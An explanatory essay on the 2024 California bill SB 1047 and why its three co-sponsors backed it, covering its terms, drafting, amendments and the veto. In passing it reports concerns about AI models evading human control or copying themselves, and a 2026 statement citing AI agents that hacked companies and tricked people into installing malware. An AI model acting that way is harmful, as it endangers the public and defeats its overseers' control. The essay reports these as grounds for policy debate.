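# Why Encode Justice and Economic Security California Co-Sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund

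## What SB 1047 proposed and what its sponsors did

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Three outside organizations were its official sponsors, which in California are groups that help develop a bill and then campaign for it.

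The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund) is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that in 2023 organized a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, since renamed Encode, is a youth-led advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 at age 15. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that her motivating example at the start was the use of algorithms in criminal justice. Economic Security California Action (Economic Security California) is a progressive economic group affiliated with Economic Security Project Action. Its main complaint about AI was that a few very large companies dominated the market.

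One would expect the Action Fund to sponsor a bill about catastrophes. It is less obvious why Encode Justice, a youth group that began by working on biased algorithms, and Economic Security California, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, co-sponsored it.

### The bill's terms

The bill would have covered very few companies. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) counted as creating a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but not the dollar ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB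 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the main computing threshold, so the bill's duties would have fallen on models not yet released.

Those duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere.

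The bill therefore did not cover discrimination, misinformation or deepfakes unless they led to disaster. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, criticized the bill for this, and that Wiener responded by pointing to other bills on many of the same problems. Encode Justice started with subjects close to the ones the bill left out, so its sponsorship needs more explanation than the Action Fund's.

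Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out how the company would test for the risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

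The shutdown requirement caused more alarm than its final wording justified. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. According to Kohler, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University nonetheless argued that people would hesitate to build on open models that someone might switch off.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Each year from 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance and a senior executive would sign a statement about it. Companies would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, who could sue over violations.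 If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to take concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and from punishing those who did. Contractors and unpaid advisers would have had the same protection. The provisions covered any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was below the bill's thresholds or the employer had broken no law. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

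Two other parts of the bill had little to do with catastrophe. One proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. The other was a set of pricing provisions for cloud companies and frontier developers, which were still in the text in June but were not in the final version.

### Where the bill came from

On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Wiener said that SB 1047 resulted from a series of conversations about AI safety (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). People he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, had asked him to talk about the subject, and he then attended a series of dinners and salons. The people he met were enthusiastic about the technology but worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs.

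Scott Alexander, who supported the bill on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says another person may also have played a part. Someone asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She planned her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office and heard some months later that he had taken it to heart. Alexander did not give her all the credit because the New York Times had traced the idea to the salons, but both accounts could be true.

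Alexander credited the sponsors with a larger role than Wiener did. He wrote that much of the bill's detail came from them and that CalCompute was Economic Security Project Action's idea. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal", he wrote, and the group's wish list was combined with the safety advocates' in one bill. This would explain much of SB 1047's final shape. But Alexander's sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, and his "apparently" suggests that he had not confirmed the deal.

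In 2023 Wiener also published a forerunner, SB 294, which outlined a bill without the full legal text. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described a scheme in which labs would rigorously test their most advanced models, tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found, and be liable for damage from foreseeable risks. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. He later sent a draft of SB 1047 to several people who ended up opposing it. He was defending himself against the charge that he had worked in secret with one side, so the details should be treated with some care, but SB 294 was publicly available.

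KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reported Wiener's statement that the legislation drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Kohler also traced the computing thresholds to that order, so no sponsor invented the bill's best-known number.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener expected an ordinary technology bill. He remembered about three months of near silence, and then an uproar on X, when a few large accounts that favored the fastest possible AI development turned against it. The main dates are these:

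- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced the bill, according to Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*.
- 2 April: the Senate Judiciary Committee considered a version dated 20 March.
- 21 May: the Senate passed the bill and sent it to the Assembly.
- 5 June, 20 June and 3 July: amended versions appeared while the bill was in the Assembly, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows.
- 15 August: the bill went forward to the Assembly floor with its heaviest amendments, which appeared in print on 19 August. A last amended version followed on 22 August.
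- 28 and 29 August: the Assembly passed the bill, and the Senate approved the amended text.
- 9 September: the bill reached the governor.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoed it.

The spring version of the bill differed considerably from the one that passed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Developers who could certify this were exempt from most of the other duties. The paperwork would go to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology.

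By June this had become a "limited duty exemption", which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22 because a company could not test a model it had not trained, and could not train the model until it had decided whether the exemption applied. That overstated the problem, since the bill let companies that could not certify go ahead under safeguards. But it was still awkward to ask companies to judge a model that did not exist, and the Assembly's privacy committee abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks. The committee also made outside audits compulsory and reworded the shutdown clause so that it no longer covered modified copies beyond the developer's control.

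The August amendments, which followed talks with industry, made the bill milder after the June amendments had tidied it and made it stricter in places. According to Tech Policy Press's list of the main August changes, the bill no longer created the Frontier Model Division, and civil penalties replaced criminal ones for perjury. The changes also reduced the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and startups that fine-tuned open models gained more protection.

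### What a sponsor does in California

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator whose name is on it. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explained that California calls that person the author. The California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines a sponsor as the lawmaker, private citizen or organization that developed a proposal and pushes for it to pass. An outside sponsor has no vote and has not necessarily given anyone money.

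The work a sponsor does varies from bill to bill. KQED's 2015 investigation, *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, quoted a former lobbyist who said it could mean drafting the legislation, writing the talking points and lobbying for votes. Sponsors also often lead the testimony at hearings. Others KQED asked described the role more loosely, and one legislative aide would say only that sponsors "share similar priorities" with the lawmaker. No rule required legislators to name their sponsors. KQED found sponsors listed on only 15 percent of bills from 2013 and 2014, and people in the capitol said privately that legislators often didn't disclose them. Wiener was open about SB 1047's sponsors from the start, but the label alone is little evidence of who did what.

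Revanur told 80,000 Hours that co-sponsors in California can be present while legislators settle the details of a bill, and that her group was in the room for "a lot of those negotiations" on SB 1047. She thought that organizations seldom get such access in other states. The work outside those negotiations included winning over labor unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating letters of support. In February 2024, she welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Revanur has an interest in describing her organization's part generously, and she did not point to a clause that Encode Justice wrote.

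The Assembly committee's June analysis provides some evidence from outside the campaign that the sponsors helped shape the bill's wording. An earlier version had excluded harms that would have been nearly as easy to cause without the AI model. Committee staff worried that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The "author and sponsors" (Wiener and the co-sponsoring groups) explained that they had only meant to exclude information people could easily find elsewhere, such as online, and the committee narrowed the clause accordingly.

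Some sponsors claim a larger role. The legislative director of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association told KQED that sponsorship meant "we take ownership". On SB 1047, Wiener made the decisions. Micheli noted that the legislature's own lawyers draft every bill and amendment, whatever language a sponsor brings, and that the author's staff deal with committees and opponents. When the Assembly committee wanted further changes on enforcement, whistleblowers and the future home of CalCompute, Wiener promised them. Revanur likewise said that many of the decisions were "downstream" of Wiener. A co-sponsor that disliked an amendment could argue against it or take its name off the bill, but could not block the amendment.

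## The Center for AI Safety Action Fund: preventing catastrophes

The Action Fund wanted SB 1047 because it thought future AI models might help cause a catastrophe and did not trust their makers to prevent one unprompted. Its letters to legislative committees and its staff's interviews make roughly this argument:

1. AI models are quickly becoming more capable, and nobody can say in advance what the next ones will be able to do.
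2. Leading scientists warn that such models could do severe harm.
3. AI companies have promised to take precautions, but nothing forces them to keep those promises.
4. Congress is unlikely to act soon.

Therefore California should make the precautions compulsory.

### Rising capabilities and the scientists' warning

In its April 2024 analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the group's first letter at length. Much of the letter's evidence came from that week's news. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had warned that AI could set off a financial meltdown. Developers had demonstrated agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions without human oversight. The letter also quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On whether more capable systems could copy themselves or cause catastrophic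 harm, METR said "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to".

METR said only that it could no longer rule out the danger. That is a reason to test models, and testing was most of what the bill would have required.

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024. He expected the first models above the bill's computing threshold to arrive in 2025. He acknowledged that some people had worried about GPT-4 before its release and that it turned out not to be very dangerous. But companies were about to train much larger models while admitting they did not know what those models would be capable of, and he thought this was a sensible time to start checking.

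The Action Fund relied for its second premise on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from May 2023. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on machine learning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. Legislators could point to these chief executives' signatures if their companies' lobbyists dismissed the danger.

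But the statement recommends no particular law, and its signatories disagreed about this one. Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 1047, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Amodei said in June 2024 that regulation of this kind was premature. Anthropic became more favorable after the August amendments. So although the statement is good evidence that serious people feared AI, it gives much weaker support for passing this bill.

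### Voluntary promises and a stalled Congress

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect them from theft. Companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul the following year. Calvin described SB 1047 as those promises with legal consequences. He saw a collective action problem in which companies might want to invest in safety, but each gained by releasing products quickly, so competition tended to override their good intentions. He thought executives who asked for regulation often wanted the government to require their rivals to do what their own companies already did, and to let them certify their own compliance.

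This gave the Action Fund an answer to complaints about cost, since companies could hardly claim that their own stated practices were ruinously expensive. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of training a model, which is under $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

It also raised the awkward question of what the law would add if companies were already doing these things. Calvin answered that the bill included outside audits, whistleblower protection and liability, which President Biden's executive order on AI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, stressed that a law would be more permanent. Goldman quoted him as saying that an executive order was "rescindable by some future administration". President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

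Calvin, who had worked in the US Senate, said he would much prefer a federal law. Congress could still pass one and override California's. But Congress had talked about data privacy for years without passing a bill, and he saw no reason to expect better on AI. Goldman reported in July 2024 that Congress had mostly given up on regulating AI until after that year's elections.

The policy writer Dean Ball interpreted Congress's inaction differently in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Senators had held forums with more than 150 people from industry, universities and elsewhere, and in May 2024 a Senate working group largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation of AI models. Ball thought Congress had studied the question and become calmer about it. That is a fair objection to the word "paralyzed", which Wiener's office used when it launched the bill. It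 weakens the Action Fund's argument less, because that argument relied only on the prediction that no federal law was coming soon.

Calvin also disagreed that a single state was too small to matter. The bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever it was based, and he thought the state's leverage came more from the size of its market than from the labs located there. He pointed to California's Proposition 12, which the Supreme Court had upheld. The ballot measure bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small cages, including pigs raised in other states.

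By June the group was also arguing more broadly, in the letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that inaction could endanger Californians and national security and derail AI's benefits. It praised the bill for its safeguards and for helping academics and startups. The quoted passage does not mention extinction, but committee staff chose the extract, so the Action Fund may not have changed its emphasis.

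### Supporting the bill without fearing rogue AI

Many people who dislike reckless companies find talk of human extinction far-fetched. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Calvin said that people could support the bill if they thought AI might help hackers or foreign states take down critical infrastructure, or help someone make a biological weapon, even if they didn't find it plausible that an AI "wakes up and kills everyone".

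The bill's text supports his point. Two of the critical harms it listed, mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, could come from a person with bad intentions. The bill also covered loss of control, and on 80,000 Hours Calvin listed systems "evading human control" among the risks it addressed, but a supporter did not have to believe in that risk.

Some people outside the AI safety community accepted this case. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office published endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's joint AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Weber was concerned that an adversary might steal a powerful model.

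SB 1047 would have regulated the company that built a model, even where the danger was a human attacker misusing it. Ng and other critics wanted rules on harmful uses instead. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that a terrorist group adapting a model for an attack will not comply with California regulations, so the developer has to put safeguards in place earlier. This seems right for deliberate mass murder. It is less persuasive for ordinary commercial products, where the business that deploys a model can be sued or fined, but the bill was not aimed at those.

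Calvin's version still depends on a prediction that future models might give attackers substantially more help than they can already get. By his own account, GPT-4 had not done so. He therefore compared the bill to home insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn down, and said that a few percent chance of a terrible outcome justifies some spending. He added that companies would not be liable if the feared harms never happened. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill would have costs even then. Calvin agreed but thought these costs would be small compared with the cost of training.

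Many opponents thought SB 1047 was too burdensome to be worthwhile as insurance against catastrophe. They expected the threat of liability to discourage companies from releasing open models, which startups and academics depend on. Calvin took that concern more seriously than most. He said he respected Jeremy Howard, an advocate of open models who did not deny that AI could be dangerous but objected on principle to restricting the publication of a model. The dispute with critics like Howard was more about what California should give up to reduce the risk than about whether the risk was real.

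### What the group brought, and what it lacked

The Action Fund existed largely to do this sort of work. In a remark quoted by Ball, Calvin said the Center had received many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". U.S. law limits how much lobbying charities can do, so they often set up a separate organization for it.

The Center's most obvious contribution was technical knowledge. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the three sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's outline, and Alexander assumed that the Center supplied much of the expertise. Ball wrote that the Center drafted the bill "in all but name", but he did not identify any clause that it wrote. Calvin recalled that Wiener was deeply involved in the details and determined to understand them. The Center probably influenced the technical provisions more than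 either partner did, but Ball's phrase probably overstates its role.

The group also had staff who could explain the subject to legislators. Calvin has law and public policy degrees from Stanford and had worked for the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*, a profile published after he moved to Encode. His colleague Thomas Woodside had studied computer science at Yale and worked at a Georgetown University research center, where he wrote technical explainers for policymakers, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The Action Fund also paid outside lobbyists. In 2024 several of them worked for a firm that also represented OpenAI, although it is unclear how much of their work concerned SB 1047.

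The Center also had connections to people who supported the bill. Hinton and Bengio had signed its statement less than a year before they endorsed the bill, so the Center probably helped bring them in. The evidence is better for Elon Musk. Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI, and *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* attributes Musk's support to that connection. Alexander guessed the same.

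The evidence for what the Action Fund lacked is mostly indirect. It does not appear to have had a mass membership that could fill a hearing room or make large numbers of calls to an office. Calvin asked Californian listeners to phone their representatives in his podcast interview. The group was also new to state politics. Alexander thought the bill's opponents won partly because they had been building political influence for decades, while "our side hasn't even existed that long".

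Its ties to labor and progressive groups also seem to have been weak. Calvin mentioned that SEIU, a large union, supported the bill, and said the sponsors had not known beforehand that parts of their coalition would back it. A group with long-standing labor allies would probably have had a better idea of who would support it.

The Center's reputation was also a handicap. Critics associated it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". Hendrycks had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill passed. After the press reported this, he announced that he would divest, but opponents could already use it against the bill.

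A youth movement and a progressive economic group would have helped with all of this, but Wiener, rather than the Action Fund, seems to have recruited them. Calvin said that the senator looked for organizations to turn his 2023 outline into full legislation and contacted all three. The documentary's maker also described the outline as a way to find co-sponsors. Someone may have suggested the other two groups to Wiener, but Calvin did not say so.

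### Were the harms speculative?

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called many of the risks science fiction. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" when it should have dealt with actual applications. According to CalChamber (2024), Lofgren wrote to Wiener that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety".

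The Senate committee's staff replied that Chamber of Progress was contradicting industry leaders and leading academics. They cited the 2023 statement and quoted Hinton and Bengio in support of the bill. This answered the claim that the fears had "no basis in reality" well, but it did little to answer Ng, since a risk that worries experts can still be hypothetical. The Center's connections proved useful here, because its own statement became the committee's main rebuttal, alongside endorsements that Wiener's office had published in February.

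Staff of both committees also quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The Assembly committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and acknowledged that models above the bill's threshold might be harmless. They still supported the bill because it required basic risk assessments and blocked a release only in extreme cases.

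The objection has since lost much of its force. Even in his veto message, quoted in a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which Wiener also signed, cited reports of AI agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this a "warning shot". The statement did not describe mass casualties or losses of $500 million, so the harms SB 1047 was written to prevent are still a prediction, even though AI systems have already attacked real targets.

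## Encode Justice: from algorithmic bias to catastrophic risk

When Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, she expected AI to do harm because judges and officials would trust biased or unreliable software to make decisions. By the time her group co-sponsored SB 1047, she was more afraid that AI would become far more capable than anyone had prepared for. Most of the group's shift in focus happened in 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, so SB 1047 did not prompt it.

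### Bail, surveillance and the White House

Revanur grew up in San José, in Silicon Valley, where both her parents are software engineers. In a late 2023 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she said she had thought algorithms were perfectly neutral until she read an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica into software that courts across the country used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The software was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones.

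A couple of years later, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a similar algorithm. Revanur thought cash bail was unjust too, but she believed that voters knew little about the alternative and that young people had almost no part in the debate. She and 20 or 30 others, many from her own or nearby schools, contacted voters, ran phone banks and worked with community organizations. The measure lost by about 13 points. Revanur counted the defeat as her group's first victory. Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI* (2023) described her more modestly, as a volunteer in a successful campaign. The few dozen teenagers probably did not decide the result, but they gained a network and a cause from the campaign.

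The group then took up facial recognition, privacy, disinformation and job losses. In 2022 it pressed the White House science office to finish the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems. Alondra Nelson, who led that project, told the Washington Post that Encode Justice had brought the issues "to life" by describing examples such as facial recognition cameras in school hallways. The Blueprint was not binding, and Revanur told the Bulletin that the next task was to pass "regulations with real teeth". That phrase fairly describes what SB 1047 offered the following year, although on a different subject.

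### How Revanur changed her mind

Revanur gave her fullest account of the change to 80,000 Hours in 2026. Friends who knew about her work had tried, with little success, to persuade her that advanced AI was dangerous. She was "fundamentally a capabilities sceptic" who doubted that the technology would ever be good enough to be dangerous in that way. ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, and using such systems every day showed her how wrong she had been. She decided that she would have to tolerate much more speculation about the future to avoid being surprised again.

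She told the story slightly differently in 2023. Politico reported then that the decisive moment came that February, when she read a New York Times article about a seductive and manipulative chatbot. The two accounts are compatible, since ChatGPT was already in wide use by then, and in neither did the AI safety community win her over by argument. This is some evidence against the suspicion that safety advocates talked a youth group into their cause. But it relies on her own word, and she had at least heard the arguments from friends before ChatGPT made them believable to her.

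Funding does not obviously explain the change either. Revanur told Politico that her group's main funder at the time was the Omidyar Network, which was set up by eBay's founder and supports many critics of Big Tech.

She had expected since 2020 that society would give AI more and more authority, but she later reversed her forecast of how good the systems would be. The reversal matters for policy because the two fears call for different laws. To protect defendants from a bad bail algorithm, a government might check its error rates for different racial groups. For a very capable model, it makes more sense to test whether the model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and an accurate, unbiased model could fail that test.

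The group publicly changed direction in the summer of 2023. Ten youth organizations, led by Revanur, sent an open letter asking congressional leaders and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. "We see this open letter as a marking point that we're pivoting", she told Politico, though the letter's requests had little to do with catastrophe. That July she attended a discussion with Vice President Kamala Harris that covered ChatGPT in classrooms, young people's mental health and the risks of advanced AI. By the end of the year she was warning in the Bulletin that humans might lose meaningful control of AI systems. She said her group was preparing for such threats while "not losing sight" of existing harms.

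### The joint statement of October 2023

It was an awkward year to hold both concerns. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had called on AI companies to pause training their most advanced models for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harms to society. They objected that the institute paid too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to damage the industry was already doing. The argument made many more people aware of a division between "AI ethics", which concentrates on problems such as bias, and "AI safety".

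Dan Hendrycks tried to head off the same complaint in May, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. According to TIME, he said the statement also covered near-term risks. But the statement is one sentence long, and extinction is the only danger from AI it mentions, so critics had some reason to be unconvinced.

Encode Justice had started on the ethics side of this division. On 25 October it joined the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organizations on the other side, in an open letter to eight members of Congress from both parties. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) rejected the "false choice" between addressing documented harms and addressing possible catastrophes, and argued that one well-designed law could reduce both.

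They wanted a law creating a federal licensing system, similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would have covered general-purpose AI and specialized systems in high-risk uses, with the strictest checks for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A new federal agency, modeled on the one that oversees car safety, would run the system.

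The next day Revanur was on the program of an AI summit held by Washington Post Live. The program also included Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader and one of the letter's recipients.

SB 1047 was much narrower than the joint letter's proposal, which would have required a company to get the government's permission to release an advanced model. The bill would have had the company assess the risks itself, and staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection emphasized that it did not set up a licensing regime. The bill also left out the joint letter's tests for bias and discrimination. The two groups may have been right that Congress could address both present and future harms, but SB 1047 covered only future ones and left present ones to other bills.

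Even the evidence in the joint letter fits SB 1047 imperfectly. The letter gave two examples of emerging danger: users had tricked GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and a drug-discovery system could design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. Revanur repeated both in the Bulletin. The chemical weapons example is close to the bill's definition of critical harm, but a specialized chemistry model would almost certainly have cost far less than $100 million to train, so SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

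### The case the group made

Encode Justice's argument for regulation started from the point that people in high school and college would live with AI for longer than the people writing its rules, yet had little say in those rules. "It's our generation that's going to inherit the impacts", Revanur told TIME in 2023. She complained to the Washington Post that policymakers valued computer science doctorates and years on Capitol Hill over "the credential of lived experience".

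This is a good reason to consult young people, but it helps a legislator less in deciding which bill to vote for. Lived experience is also more useful on some subjects than on others. Students know better than most senators what it is like to go to school under surveillance, but they have no special knowledge of whether a future AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Young people also disagree with one another. Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Post that nobody should treat their views as a "monolith". She was working with hundreds of young activists to oppose children's online safety bills, while Design It For Us, a youth coalition that included Revanur, was campaigning for two federal bills on children's online privacy and safety.

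The group's second argument was that AI companies should not regulate themselves. Revanur's main evidence was social media, which lawmakers took seriously only after its effects on young people were well documented. She returned to it in *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety* (2024), an article she wrote with the actor Jason George while the bill was on the governor's desk. They argued that a handful of companies were making major harms more likely "without our society's consent" and asking the public to trust them to manage the danger.

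The Action Fund also distrusted the companies, but for a different reason. Nathan Calvin blamed competition, which could push even well-meaning executives to release products too quickly. Revanur and George's complaint about consent would apply even to a company with no competitors. It is more about democracy than safety, and someone could accept it while thinking the risk of catastrophe was fairly low.

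They also pointed out that OpenAI had just rated a new system a "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its predecessor. That supports their claim that the danger was growing, but it is weaker support for their distrust, since OpenAI ran the test and published the result though no law required it to. A stronger reason for distrust is that a company can stop publishing such results whenever it likes.

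These two complaints, about who has a say and who checks the companies, also connected the group's earlier work on algorithmic bias with its newer concern about catastrophic risk. A court that adopts a biased risk score and a company that releases a dangerous model both impose a risk on people who had no part in the decision, often before any outsider has examined the system. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute therefore wanted civil society, academics and the public to have more influence over AI policy, and industry to have less.

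Problems with a common cause can still need separate remedies. SB 1047 would have done nothing about the kind of software that brought Revanur into politics. A bail algorithm costs far less to train than the bill's $100 million threshold, and it harms individual defendants rather than causing the large-scale disasters the bill was meant to prevent.

### A technical letter

Very little of this argument appears in the long extract from Encode Justice's letter that staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed in April 2024. The extract does not mention young people, bias or social media. It begins with the bill's size and cost thresholds and points out that no public model had yet reached them. It then lists the safeguards: testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on any dangerous abilities the tests revealed, and monitoring afterward, with a shutdown if necessary.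 It ends with an assurance that the bill would not burden small startups or academics.

The Action Fund's letter, by contrast, dealt with extinction and AI agents that could act without human oversight. A reader of the two extracts without the signatures could easily have mistaken Encode Justice for the technical sponsor.

The summary was broadly accurate, but it left out the spring version's exemption for developers who could certify in advance that a model would not be dangerous. The group also told senators that companies would have to monitor released models continuously, whereas the committee's staff described a duty to reassess safeguards periodically.

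Committee staff chose the passage, so the full letter may have said more about young people. A sponsor also had a practical reason to focus on what the bill required, since legislators new to frontier models needed to know that. Revanur had told Politico in 2023 that congressional offices seldom had a technology specialist and that state legislatures tended to be worse. She could make the generational argument in person, as a witness at the Assembly hearing in June.

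In the extract, Encode Justice told the committee that the bill promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies", which seems to conflict with the group's distrust of industry. Revanur's remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest that this was deliberate. She described an "incredibly effective" method in which advocates find something that a couple of AI companies already do voluntarily and write it into law for all of them. Companies then have trouble calling the requirement impossible. The method's weakness is that it starts from what companies have already agreed to do, and Revanur accepted that more dangerous models might call for more aggressive laws.

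### A spokesperson, her staff and 900 volunteers

Revanur was probably the group's most visible contribution. She was a Californian still in college, and journalists already knew her. Politico had compared her to the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and TIME had made her the youngest person on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In spring 2024 KQED told Californian listeners that she was fast becoming "the leading Gen Z voice on generative AI". The Action Fund had lawyers and researchers who could explain the bill, but they were unlikely to attract that kind of coverage.

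Press attention does not necessarily change votes. The Washington Post reported that many young activists struggled to get policymakers to take their advice seriously, even when the policymakers were happy to meet them. But it also described a case where youth lobbying worked. A Senate aide said Design It For Us had played a key part in persuading lawmakers to drop a parental consent rule for teenagers from the Kids Online Safety Act, and Blumenthal, the bill's lead sponsor, said the activists had significantly changed his view. Those activists were talking about their own use of social media, however, and a young witness on SB 1047 could not offer the same firsthand knowledge, though they could speak for people with a long future at stake.

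Through Design It For Us, the group was also allied with campaigners on children's online safety, who were in contact with youth climate activists and with March for Our Lives, the student movement for gun control. Its political staff could make the case to older people too. The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians* quoted Sunny Gandhi, who had an opinion article supporting the bill to his name, on the "moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street". Any consumer group could have made that appeal to the general public. Staff also did much of a sponsor's less visible work, such as approaching unions and actors.

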